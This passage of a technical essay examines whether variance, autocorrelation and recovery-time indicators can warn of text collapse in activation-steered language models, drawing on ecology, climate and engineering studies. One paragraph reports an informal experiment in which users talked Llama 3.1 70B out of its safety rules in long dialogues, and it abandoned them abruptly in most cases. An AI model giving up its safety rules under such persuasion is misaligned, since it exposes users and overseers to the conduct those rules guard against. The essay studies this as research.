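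One way to avoid this problem is to estimate recovery in many directions at once. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) projects hidden states onto a smaller set of directions and, for each regime the model can be in, fits a linear rule that predicts the next state from the current one. The fit explained about 72% of the variation one step ahead for Llama 2 70B and 69% for a Gemma model. The paper studied misleading prompts, but one could fit the same kind of rule at each steering strength. The rule's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which a displacement shrinks per step in the direction that recovers most slowly, so it would replace the lag-1 autocorrelation. If it rose toward 1 before the text broke down, that would be good evidence of slowing.

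Statistics on hidden states can distinguish good text from bad. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) combines two measures from neuroscience into one index, which separated structured reasoning from repetitive output and, by a wide margin, from noisy sampling. But to serve as an early warning, an index has to change while the replies are still good, not just detect repetition once it has begun.

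### Variance that rises without any slowing

Variance is the easiest of the indicators to compute on a steered model, and also the easiest to misread. Go back to the behavior with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(α − 0.5))), an invented curve. Score a reply 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of the score is p(1 − p):

| α | Probability of the behavior | Variance | Autocorrelation of independent replies |
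|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 11.9% | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

Between α = 0.3 and α = 0.5 the variance rises fourteenfold because the curve is getting steeper. The slope of the curve is 20 · p(1 − p), which is exactly 20 times the variance. No state loses stability and no recovery slows, although on a plot the rise would look like a textbook approach to a tipping point.

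Such a rise could still warn of a sudden change in behavior, but with yes/no scores the variance is a function of p and adds no information beyond it. A researcher who has counted the replies that show the behavior already has the warning, and has already done the grading that the warning was supposed to make unnecessary. At α = 0.3, 32 replies would also contain no instance of the behavior 56% of the time, and in those cases the measured variance would be zero.

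Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a more general relation between slope and variance for their simplified model, in the course of explaining why most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall. Write E(α) for the average of M(z), the log-probability gap defined earlier, over the steered next-token distribution:

E(α) = Σ p_α(z) · M(z)

The probability of token z changes at the rate

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − E(α))

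Multiplying by M(z) and adding up over all tokens gives

dE/dα = Σ p_α(z) · M(z)² − E(α)²

The right-hand side is the variance of M, so the slope of the average equals the variance at every steering strength. Physicists call similar identities fluctuation–response relations. In these relations, how much a system fluctuates on its own determines how strongly it responds to a push.

The earlier example with "the" (M = 0), "gloomy" (M = 1) and "despair" (M = 2) gives these values:

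| α | Average of M | Variance of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

At α = 2, the variance predicts that raising α by 0.1 will raise the average by about 0.064, and it does. A researcher can therefore use the distribution at one steering strength to estimate how fast it will change as α increases, without steering harder or grading any replies. The estimate is reliable only for small changes in α. From α = 1, the variance predicts a rise of 0.34 by α = 2, but the actual rise is 0.50.

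The identity holds only if the logits change in proportion to α. In a real transformer, the later blocks and the final normalization make this relation nonlinear, so the slope and variance would agree only roughly.

The same arithmetic is also a problem for the token series, where sampling supplies the shocks and steering changes their size. In the table, the variance of a single sampled token grows fivefold between α = 0 and α = 2. The variance of the series would then grow fivefold even if the recovery rate stayed the same, which is a good reason never to use variance alone on a steered model.

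A rise of this kind has already looked like a critical point in an experiment. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) arranged language-model agents on square grids and measured how much their overall agreement fluctuated at different temperatures. With the small model phi4-mini, the fluctuations peaked sharply near a temperature of 0.2. The peak also grew with grid size at almost the rate physicists expect at the critical point of a simple magnet. But the agents hardly influenced one another, so they could not form the large coordinated groups that a critical point requires. Their built-in preference for one answer had dropped from about 2.7 to almost zero within a temperature range of 0.2. The paper concludes that this steep drop produced the peak and that the match with the magnet was a coincidence.

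### The nearest measurements

One informal experiment, which involved no steering, looked for a spike in activation variance before sudden changes in behavior and found none. The experimenter held 26 long dialogues with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In 14 of them the model had an instruction never to use contractions, and in the other 12 the user tried to talk it out of its safety rules. The model eventually broke the instruction or its safety rules in 21 dialogues, and in 20 of these it did so abruptly, most often around turn 10.

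This is only weak evidence against the indicators. The experimenter recorded activations every five turns, so a dialogue that broke around turn 10 has one or two snapshots from before the break, too few to show a trend. Comparing across dialogues doesn't help much, because a variance estimated from 14 of them has a relative standard error of about 39%, so even a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance. The number of turns is also a different control parameter from α. The experiment does show that a jump in behavior is much easier to find than the slowing that might precede it.

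Nakaishi and colleagues' temperature study, first posted in 2024, is the best-known report of critical slowing down in ordinary generated text. They drew 10,000 texts from Pythia 160M, a small English model, at each of 20 temperatures from 0.1 to 2, and computed the share of texts with a proper noun at each position. This share took longest to settle at temperatures near 1. Above about 1 it quickly reached a steady value, and at low temperatures it quickly settled into persistent oscillations because the texts repeat themselves.

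They also calculated the variance across texts in the proportion of proper nouns, and multiplied it by text length. Above the critical temperature, this product levels off as texts get longer. At lower temperatures it keeps growing in proportion to length, because a text stuck in a loop about schools in the United States stays full of proper nouns while one stuck in a different loop has none. Models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and models trained on five other languages showed the same pattern.

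Settling was slowest at a temperature of 1, where the model also predicted real text best. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.6 would make settling faster as the text turned to gibberish, and lowering it would also make settling faster as the text became repetitive. If a steering vector pushes a model out of fluent writing in either of these ways, the indicators could fall as collapse approaches.

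It is not settled whether temperature tunes a model through a critical point. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) applies the same temperature rule to artificial languages with a known hierarchical structure, which removes the effects of imperfect training and model architecture. It reports slowly decaying correlations in these languages but no apparent critical temperature. Long memory in a text can therefore come from the structure of the language, so long memory measured at one value of α is not evidence of a nearby tipping point.

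### How to test for slowing

A test on a steered model has to rule out steep curves, changing noise and long-range correlations in text as causes of an apparent warning. It should start with a small trial sweep of steering strengths to find roughly where the replies to each prompt collapse. The researcher then writes down the prompts, the strengths, the definition of collapse and the pattern that would count as slowing before generating new replies for the test itself. The numerical criteria for repetition and early cut-off in *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* could define collapse without a judge model.

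Setting the criterion before a test makes failures visible. Before the first stage of the passage-time tests, Jones required all 24 forecasts to come within one repetition of the measured time. One forecast missed by two repetitions, and Jones reported that the criterion was not met. Someone who chose the tolerance afterwards could have reported a complete success.

The tested strengths should be spaced more closely near the expected collapse because, near a fold, recovery time doubles each time the remaining distance falls to a quarter. If a prompt collapses at α = 8, recovery should take twice as long at 7 as at 4, and four times as long at 7.75. These ratios are approximate, since the fold formula may not hold as far out as α = 4 and sampling noise can cause collapse at a lower strength. But if recovery is equally fast at all three strengths, either no stable state is weakening or it weakens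 too late to give a useful warning.

To measure recovery directly, the researcher keeps the steering vector on and adds a second, smaller push for a few tokens. The push has to be larger than the rounding errors. Jones's estimate of the effect of rounding implies that with errors of 0.2%, typical of the low-precision numbers many models run on, a push of 0.1% would appear to grow almost threefold in a single step, even in a very stable system. The push also has to be small enough not to send the reply straight into collapse. Repeating the experiment with half the push is a good check, because the recovery time should stay the same. The researcher needs to push in several directions, since nobody knows in advance which one recovers slowly.

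After the push ends, the words the model wrote under it stay in the text, and the model also keeps the intermediate results it stored for those positions, which it can use when computing every later token. A researcher can separate these two effects by recomputing the stored results from the text alone, without the push, in half of the runs. If recovery is just as slow in those runs, the words are causing the delay.

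A pushed reply usually won't return to the wording of an undisturbed one, so the test has to compare averages over many replies, such as the average relevance of the next few sentences to the question. Suppose the push lowers relevance by 20 points out of 100, the gap later shrinks to 10 points, and individual replies vary with a standard deviation of 25. With 100 pushed and 100 undisturbed replies, the estimated recovery rate has a standard error of about 57% of its value. With 1,000 of each, the error falls to about 18%, which is enough to detect a fourfold slowdown and probably a twofold one. Testing 12 strengths on 20 prompts with this larger sample would take 480,000 replies, about a third as many as Fan and colleagues graded for their whole dataset.

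A second experiment tests for hysteresis, as Jones did in the artificial loop. The model writes, say, 200 tokens at one steering strength, then continues the same text at a slightly higher one. The strength keeps rising in this way past the point of collapse, then comes back down gradually. If the text breaks down at α = 8 on the way up but becomes coherent again only at α = 5 on the way down, then at strengths in between it can be either coherent or broken.

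In ordinary generation, the text could produce the same result, because a page of repeated words makes further repetition likely at any strength. The researcher should therefore give the collapsed text to the unsteered model and measure how long it takes to recover. A run of equal length at constant α is also necessary, since some replies might collapse because they are long and not because α has risen. When the sweep is repeated at half the speed, the gap between the two thresholds should shrink toward zero if the model is only slow to respond, but stay open if both states are stable. Even a slow sweep can mislead. Some apparently chaotic runs of Jones's loop took as many as 97,500 steps to settle into repetition, far longer than any reply.

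The indicators also need controls that could expose false alarms. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector show whether a rise in an indicator is specific to the behavior or follows from any strong push. In Jones's loop, random vectors disturbed the dynamics at least as much as a meaningful one did, so the rise could easily turn out not to be specific. Behaviors with gradual dose-response curves should produce no alarm. Steep curves without hysteresis are a harder control, because variance will rise there but recovery time should not. Finally, the researcher can hold α fixed well below collapse and raise the sampling temperature slightly. This makes the shocks larger without bringing the model closer to its limit in α, so a statistic that responds to it as strongly as to steering can't be used to distinguish larger shocks from approaching collapse.

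## False alarms and missed warnings

The fourth premise is that false alarms and missed warnings are rare enough for the indicators to be useful. Nobody seems to have measured either error rate on a steered language model. Ecologists, climate scientists and engineers have tried the indicators on many other systems, with very uneven results.

### Where the indicators have worked

The clearest successes come from experiments in which researchers deliberately push a system toward a transition. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) blew air through a one-meter tube containing an electrically heated wire mesh. At about 600 watts of heating, the quiet air abruptly begins to oscillate. They raised the voltage while a sensor took 10,000 pressure readings per second. Lag-1 autocorrelation began near zero and passed 0.4, which is outside its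 normal fluctuations, well before the oscillations grew. Variance rose only as the oscillations set in, so even in this near-ideal experiment, one of the two main indicators gave no useful warning.

Whole ecosystems have also shown warning signals. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. The variance and autocorrelation of their water quality and plankton measurements rose as the lake approached its shift. Wang and colleagues studied sediment from a lake that had turned murky and found traces of flickering from years before the final change.

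A steering experiment is more like the heated tube than the lake, because the researcher sets the parameter, can repeat a run at will and can collect as much data as the budget allows. But in these cases the researchers already knew that a transition was coming or had happened, so the studies show how often an indicator rises before a transition, but not how often it rises when no transition follows.

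### Alarms without danger

Recovery can slow before a change that does no harm. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, cite work by Kéfi and colleagues, who found that the rises in the indicators typical of a fold also precede more benign bifurcations and smooth transitions. Wagner and Eisenman (2015), in *False alarms*, reported the same problem in climate science, where the indicators wrongly pointed to an abrupt loss of sea ice. Masuda's harmless system with steadily rising variance is another example.

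Steering can easily meet this condition. Many concepts appear gradually as α rises, and switching a model from English to Chinese requires passing through a range of α where both languages are likely. If recovery slowed there, the indicator would correctly detect the slowing, but the text would be in no danger of breaking down.

Changing noise causes false alarms as well. Larger disturbances raise the variance, and longer-lasting ones raise the autocorrelation. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* derives the effect for a system that recovers at rate k while the disturbances themselves fade at rate β. With one measurement per unit of time, the lag-1 autocorrelation is

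(k · e^(−β) − β · e^(−k)) / (k − β)

For k = 1 and momentary shocks, the autocorrelation is 0.37. It rises to 0.60 if the disturbances fade at rate β = 2, and to 0.85 if they fade at β = 0.5, although the system recovers equally fast in all three cases. The fold example in the section on critical slowing down reached 0.61 after covering three quarters of the distance to the fold. Disturbances that last slightly longer can therefore raise the autocorrelation about as much as moving most of the way to a tipping point.

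A steering vector that keeps a model on one theme could have this effect, because successive words would push the reply in similar directions. Measuring how long the model takes to recover from a deliberate disturbance would avoid the problem.

### Looking back from a collapse

In 1968, the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that rested on a calculation. An expert had testified that a randomly chosen person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the description of the culprit. It is a mistake to treat that figure as the chance that a matching person is innocent, because among millions of people, someone else may match too. Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

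Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found the same mistake in tests of tipping-point indicators. They simulated populations that recover from small losses but die out below a threshold. All the populations followed the same rules under constant conditions, so no bifurcation was approaching, but 266 of them collapsed by chance. In the 500 samples before each collapse, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more strongly than in the simulations as a whole.

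The further a population gets from its stable state, the more strongly it is pulled back, so it can collapse by chance only if a quick run of random shocks pushes it to the threshold. During that run, successive values are similar to each other and far from the average. If the run fills enough of the last few windows, both indicators, autocorrelation and variance, rise.

A researcher who searches old records for collapses and then checks whether the indicators rose will therefore find too many apparent successes. Experiments with replicates avoid this bias because they also include the cases without a collapse. A stricter statistic also helped in the simulations. Boettiger and Hastings fitted an explicit model of a system approaching a fold and detected no approach in any of the 266 cases.

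Drake, another ecologist, suggested using the bias to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings replied with simulations of a system that has only one stable state and so cannot tip. The same upward trends preceded its excursions of about 3.6 standard deviations from that state. The trends therefore signal any large excursion, whether or not a collapse follows. They also appear too late to be of much use. The wait for an excursion of size L grows exponentially with L², but the excursion's duration grows only with the logarithm of L.

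The equivalent mistake in steering would be to collect only replies that broke down and examine the tokens just before the breakdown. If replies fall into repetition by chance, those tokens could show rising autocorrelation at any α. An easy remedy is to run the same analysis on replies that stayed coherent at the same strength.

### Collapses that arrive unannounced

The 266 chance collapses also show how warnings can be missed. No condition had changed, so even an indicator that worked perfectly would have given no warning. The same may well be true of steering, if replies collapse by falling into a repetition trap by chance. Counting how often they do so would then be more informative than measuring their autocorrelation.

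Epileptic seizures may be another case. Pavithran and Sujith cite an analysis by Wilkat and colleagues that found no evidence of critical slowing down before seizures in people. Those researchers suspect that several tipping mechanisms act together in the brain.

Warnings also fail when the parameter changes too fast. In the heated tube, the warning time between the autocorrelation alarm and the onset of oscillation scaled as the heating rate to the power −0.76. Doubling the rate cut the warning time by about 41%, and a tenfold increase cut it by about 83%. On a fast ramp, the transition itself also lagged, with oscillation beginning at a heating power about 470 watts higher than under slow heating.

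The problem is worse when the speed of change causes the tipping. Rodal, Krumscheid and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models*, describe Ritchie and Sieber's finding that variance and autocorrelation increased in this kind of transition, but only some time after the stable state was moving fastest, which may be too late to serve as a warning.

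An ordinary steered reply is an extreme case of fast change. α jumps from zero to its full value at the first steered token, so there is no gradual approach in which a trend could appear. A researcher can create one by sweeping α slowly before the model is deployed, but a monitor that only observes the deployed model can't.

Even a slow approach to a tipping point gives no warning if there is too little data. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, simulated a honey bee colony at a series of constant death rates approaching the rate at which the colony dies out. Their model has a bifurcation that recovery slows before. With one year of data at each death rate, neither variance nor autocorrelation showed a lasting significant trend, however often they sampled. Detecting significant trends required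 about 1,600 days of data at each rate.

Recovery in the bee model takes roughly 13 to 18 days, so a one-year series covers only 20 to 30 recovery times, and a 1,600-day series covers about 100. If a steered model needed 20 tokens to recover from a disturbance, a 500-token reply would cover 25 recovery times, about as many as the one-year series. Recovery in the bee model slowed by only about 28% over the range tested, and a larger slowdown would be detectable with less data. A researcher can also pool many replies at each α, but someone monitoring a single conversation has only the tokens in it.

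### Measuring the wrong thing

Stable motion in other directions can mask a real slowdown. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* gives a formula for a measurement that mixes one direction approaching a fold with another that stays stable, which can be used to calculate how much warning is lost.

Suppose the stable direction accounts for 90% of the measured variance at the start, and a researcher raises the alarm when the total has risen by 50%. If the measurement covered only the slowing direction, the alarm would come with 44% of the distance to the tipping point remaining. With the stable direction included, the variance along the slowing direction must grow sixfold to trigger the alarm, and by then less than 3% of the distance remains. A researcher who ignored the stable direction's contribution would still believe that 44% was left.

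The same analysis finds that variance rises more steeply toward the fold when disturbances are long-lasting than when they are momentary. But long-lasting disturbances also increase autocorrelation, which makes variance harder to estimate, so the steeper rise may be no easier to detect. In systems with inertia, strong damping can keep autocorrelation close to 1 from the start, which leaves it little room to rise.

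Simulations by Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, show how much depends on the choice of variable. The simulated networks had 43 to 217 oscillators, which synchronize once the coupling between them is strong enough. Kato and Masuda raised the coupling in small steps and applied TIPMOC, Masuda's method for detecting an accelerating rise, to several indicators. When they recorded every oscillator, each indicator gave an alarm in all 900 runs. The next table shows the results when they recorded only three to five.

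| Oscillators recorded | Variance of the group's synchrony | Variance of individual phases |
|---|---|---|
| The most informative, chosen close to the transition | 1% | 100% |
| The most informative, chosen halfway to the transition | 2% | 88% |
| Random | 2% | 82% |
| The least connected | 0% | 35% |

Each percentage is the share of runs with an alarm before the transition. Both columns describe the same runs, so a researcher tracking only the group's synchrony would have missed almost every transition that the other variance revealed. Every run ended in a transition, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

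Researchers have an advantage with language models because they can record every activation. But finding the most informative directions may require data from close to the collapse, so researchers would already need to know roughly where it is.

In one climate model, whether variance rose or fell before a tipping point depended on which variable was measured. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues, 2023) used a model in which low clouds break up abruptly as carbon dioxide increases. Before the breakup, autocorrelation did not trend upward in any of the model's five variables. Variance rose only for the fraction of sky covered by cloud (τ = 0.89). It fell steadily in two other variables (τ = −0.83 and −0.69), which would normally suggest that the system was becoming more stable.

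Although the generic statistics failed, a neural network that had learned how the clouds behave before the breakup, combined with partial knowledge of the physics, forecast the date almost two and a half years ahead with an error of 10 days.

### Nine lakes and ten beehives

Outside controlled experiments, several of these problems usually occur together. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long records of plankton from nine lakes. They first checked which abrupt changes looked like folds, using three criteria: a jump in response to a small environmental change, two distinct states, and signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 plankton communities met these criteria, and no lake met them for both its plant and its animal plankton. The indicators therefore probably cannot anticipate some of the changes that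 ecologists had accepted as regime shifts.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the indicators on 44 series that led up to a fold-like transition and 242 that did not. They chose the detrending method that worked best on the transitioning series, which favored the indicators. With yearly data, the usual rolling-window analysis of a single series classified only 29% correctly. The best method combined several kinds of plankton and reached 71%, but its 95% credible interval ran from 47% to 87%, so it might be no better than chance. The yearly series were short, with a median of 17 years, and the classification of the lakes was itself a best guess.

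They also tested EWSNet, a neural network trained to recognize approaching transitions. On monthly data, one version correctly identified 92% of the transitioning series but 20% of the harmless ones. A version trained on rescaled data correctly identified 12% and 77%, respectively. A routine choice about data preparation therefore determined whether the detector nearly always raised an alarm or rarely did.

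Proverbio and colleagues followed their simulations with a test on ten real hives in northern Italy. Five were infested with *Varroa* mites, and five were treated against them. Four of the infested colonies died, and the other six colonies survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing infested from treated hives by the trend in each statistic.

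| Statistic | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group, these figures have a standard error of about 0.19, so none of them differs clearly from chance. Mean temperature, which requires no theory of tipping points, scored highest in both columns.

The researchers also used the same hives to derive alarm thresholds for the trend in mean temperature. With daily averages, the alarm went off in all six colonies that survived but in only two of the four that died. With 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten. They note that alarms in healthy hives tended to come closer to the autumn drop in temperature, and that even an imperfect warning a month ahead might help a beekeeper.

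Temperature was a poor proxy for the health of a colony because it could stay stable while the number of bees fell. The fluctuations were also long-lasting, and some sudden shifts in the indicators coincided with people handling the sensors. The colony models satisfy the second premise, because their healthy state loses stability gradually, but the indicators fail the fourth. The same could happen with a steered model, since an activation statistic may be as loosely related to text quality as temperature is to the number of bees.

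### The threshold for an alarm

Every monitor needs a threshold for how large a rise in the indicator counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more transitions but also produces more false alarms. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of transitions caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, also by Boettiger and Hastings, measures the trade-off for three data sets: a simulated population, laboratory water fleas and an Antarctic ice core. For each, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, then generated 500 artificial series from each model. Their indicator was the trend in variance, measured by Kendall's τ.

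| Data set | Points per series | Transitions detected at a 5% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate when detecting 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, a strict threshold did no better than sounding the alarm at random in 5% of cases. These conditions were favorable, since the artificial transitions were in fact folds. Comparing how well the two models fitted each series worked better, detecting 61%, 34% and 100% of transitions at the same 5% false-alarm rate. The ice-core series therefore contained a clear signal that the trend in variance did not show.

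### What one alarm is worth

Even good error rates can produce mostly false alarms if collapse is rare. Suppose that 1 strength step in 20 comes just before a collapse. An indicator gives an alarm at 80% of those steps (its sensitivity) and at 20% of the others (its false-alarm rate). Over 1,000 steps, the expected counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse at the next step | 40 | 10 | 50 |
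| No collapse at the next step | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms are correct, or 17%. In general, if b is the share of steps that precede a collapse, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is correct is

s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Quoting the 80% as the chance of a coming collapse is the prosecutor's fallacy. At the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half the alarms to be correct. The absence of an alarm is more useful because it lowers the chance of a collapse at the next step from 5% to 1.3%, although the 10 missed collapses still happen without an alarm.

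Checking the indicator repeatedly during a sweep also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a researcher makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Keeping the overall chance at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per check, and the stricter threshold would miss more collapses.

If 20 independent checks each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Overlapping windows lower that chance because successive checks share most of their data. If the 20 checks carried as much independent information as five, for example, it would be about 23%. But false alarms would then tend to come in runs, because the same unusual data remain in the window for several steps. A rule that requires three alarms in a row would make a false alarm very unlikely with independent checks,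 but it offers much less protection with overlapping windows.

Overlapping windows can also make the 5% false-alarm rate wrong. The standard significance test for Kendall's τ assumes independent values, but overlapping windows share data. With enough data, the test gives a significant result whether or not a transition is coming. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a stable system, and one of the resulting series had a τ of 0.7 for autocorrelation. A researcher can avoid the overlap by generating new replies at each steering strength and computing the indicator from those replies alone.

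### What each error costs

The right threshold depends on what the steering is for. When a researcher tests steering strengths in a laboratory, a missed warning wastes a few replies but helps locate the strength at which behavior collapses. A false alarm can do more harm, because the researcher may stop early and miss the range in which steering works best.

In a product, users see the broken text, but false alarms cause problems there too. If the vector suppresses a dangerous behavior, lowering α in response to a false alarm lets more of that behavior through. The example above has 190 false alarms and 40 correct ones, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if a collapse is more than 4.75 times as bad as a needless stop.

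Instead of ending the sweep after an alarm, the researcher could generate and grade a few replies at the next strength before using it. In the example, this would require grading replies at 230 steps instead of 1,000. Even with perfect grading, this approach would miss the one collapse in five that comes without an alarm.

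## Predictors that use the model's own activations

Researchers can compute generic indicators such as variance and autocorrelation from a model's activations, but they can also use those activations to train a classifier on graded replies. They have little reason to compute the indicators unless these warn more reliably than the classifier, or work where nobody has graded any replies. Steering strength is an even simpler predictor. If most concepts break down above α = 8 on some model, that value can serve as a crude warning threshold.

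A predictor might use a model's activations at α = 6 to detect that this steering strength is already too high (recognition), or its activations at α = 5 to predict that 6 would be too high (anticipation). Generic indicators are supposed to provide anticipation. Most predictors that researchers have built for steered models provide only recognition, although some do so within the first few tokens of a reply.

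### SteerBoost: six tokens with steering and the same six without

Fan and colleagues trained a predictor called SteerBoost on ASTEER, their collection of graded replies. For a given prompt, concept and α, it works in four steps:

1. The steered model writes the first six tokens of a reply. The program records the residual stream at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6, both at the steered layer and at six later layers, the last of them 15 layers further on.
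2. The model processes the prompt and the same six tokens again with steering off. Because the text is identical, any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the steering vector.
3. The program compares the steered activation h′ with the unsteered activation h at each of the 28 combinations of token and layer. It computes how closely h′ points along the steering vector v, how closely h′ still points along h, how long the difference h′ − h is, and how closely that difference points along v. It also tracks how these quantities change from the first token to later ones.
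4. A classifier takes these numbers, together with α and the length of v, and estimates the probability that the full reply will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. The classifier is a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

At the steered layer, h′ − h equals αv, so it points along v. Later blocks then turn the difference away from v. For difference-of-means vectors, the two most useful kinds of feature were how far the difference turns away from v and how closely the steered activation itself points along v. Both were more useful than the size of the difference.

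The researchers trained the classifier on 120 concepts and tested it on new prompts for those concepts and on 30 new concepts. They scored it with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three outcomes so that a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. Each F1 score combines recall and precision. For the over-steered outcome, recall is the share of over-steered replies that the classifier labels as over-steered, and precision is the share of its "over-steered" labels that are correct.

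For difference-of-means vectors, macro-F1 was about 0.80 on known concepts. Fan and colleagues put it at about 0.72 on unseen ones, although the scores they list for the full set of features are slightly lower for two of the three models. They also retrained the classifier on one group of features at a time:

| Features | Known concepts | Unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80–0.81 | 0.69–0.72 |
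| Directions and distances only | 0.74–0.76 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Changes from token to token only | 0.69–0.70 | 0.67–0.70 |
| α and the length of v only | 0.68–0.78 | 0.52–0.64 |

The classifier in the last row, which receives only α and the length of the vector, comes surprisingly close to the full version on known concepts for one of the models. Every concept has its own vector, so the classifier can probably use the length to identify the concept and predict from the strengths that worked for it in training. This doesn't work for unseen concepts, where the activations add much more.

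Over-steering was the easiest outcome to detect, with a recall of 87% to 93%. Most of the errors were successful replies that the classifier labeled as under-steered. The recall figures cover the whole grid of strengths, including those far above the point where the text breaks down. Over-steering is presumably easier to recognize there than just past the limit, where a warning matters most. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms.

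The first two tokens supplied over 75% of the information the classifier used, measured by how much each feature improved its trees. Its recall near 90% suggests that many over-steered replies in ASTEER are either broken from the start or almost certain to break. If steered replies mostly started well and fell into repetition by chance after a few hundred tokens, the first two tokens could reveal the risk of collapse but not which replies would collapse. Many over-steered replies may therefore have no long stretch of healthy text in which to observe recovery slowing.

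### What the strength search saves

Fan and colleagues also used SteerBoost to search for a good steering strength. For each prompt and concept, the steered model writes a few tokens at every candidate strength, and the classifier ranks the strengths by their predicted chance of success. The model then writes full replies at the highest-ranked strengths, one after another, until the judge model accepts one or the search reaches a limit.

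With a limit of 20 full replies, SteerBoost's search reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while decoding about 11% as many tokens. It needed about 40% as many tokens as a much simpler method that tries strengths in ascending order and stops at the first success. SteerBoost's absolute success rate is below 98%, because for some prompts and concepts no strength on the grid works and even the exhaustive search fails. The judge grades fewer replies than in an exhaustive search, but still up to 20 per prompt.

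With respect to α, all the results that use activations are recognition, because each method has to run the model at a given strength before assessing it. The classifier forecasts how a reply will end, but only at the strength already in use, and the search applies every candidate strength for a few tokens before ranking it. The classifier that receives only α and the length of v uses inputs known before the model runs, so its scores of 0.52 to 0.64 on unseen concepts measure anticipation. A generic indicator that claims to anticipate collapse should at least beat those scores.

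Detecting a collapse takes so few tokens that it can often replace predicting one. A researcher at α = 5 who wants to know whether the model collapses at α = 6 can have it write six tokens at that setting, run the classifier on them and discard them before any user sees them. By comparison, the earlier fold example needed about 105 data points at each setting to show a rise in autocorrelation.

The main advantage of the generic indicators is that they need no graded failures. ASTEER, by comparison, contains 337,500 replies per model for difference-of-means vectors. The classifier kept some of its accuracy when the researchers trained it on one type of steering vector and tested it on the other, but they tried this on only one model, with 1.7 billion parameters. A new model would probably need its own graded replies.

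Researchers could also use ASTEER to compare SteerBoost directly with variance and autocorrelation. They could compute SteerBoost's features at one strength, train the classifier to predict the label at the next higher strength, and test how well variance and autocorrelation predict the same labels on the same prompts.

### Signs of collapse in the next-token probabilities

Two other warning signs require no training: probability concentrating on a few tokens, and output that no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest keeping the steering strength α below the point where either occurs. Within that range, they would pick the strength at which the output shows the concept most often while the loss in prediction quality stays under a fixed limit.

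Concentration is easy to measure at each token. To measure dependence on the prompt, a researcher can steer the model on two unrelated prompts and compare the next-token distributions. In the earlier example, the unsteered probabilities of "the", "gloomy" and "despair" were 89%, 10% and 1%. Suppose a second prompt gives the same tokens 30%, 60% and 10%. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving 59% of the probability. This falls to 18% at α = 3 and 1% at α = 6, because the model now almost always picks "despair" after either prompt.

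These signs describe the model's behavior at the steering strength already in use. They change gradually, so a researcher could extrapolate them to slightly higher strengths, but neither has an obvious alarm threshold. For example, a model steered to answer in capitals may concentrate its probability on fewer tokens than usual even when it is working properly.

Concentration can also fail to predict a collapse. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, studied repetition in unsteered models. In one experiment they adjusted the temperature at every token to hold the entropy constant, so the probabilities did not become more concentrated. At an entropy of 1.0, only about 5% of the continuations avoided collapse, which suggests that repetition does not always come from growing concentration.

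### Text whose path loses dimensions

Du and Tanaka-Ishii propose a different measure, the correlation dimension. At each token, the model's log-probabilities for all possible next tokens form one point in a very large space, and a reply traces a path through that space. Let C(ε) be the share of pairs of points on the path that lie closer together than ε. The dimension d is the exponent in

C(ε) ∝ ε^d

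Doubling ε doubles the number of close pairs if the points fill a line (d = 1) and quadruples it if they fill a flat surface (d = 2). When a model repeats the same few sentences, the points keep landing in the same places, and d falls.

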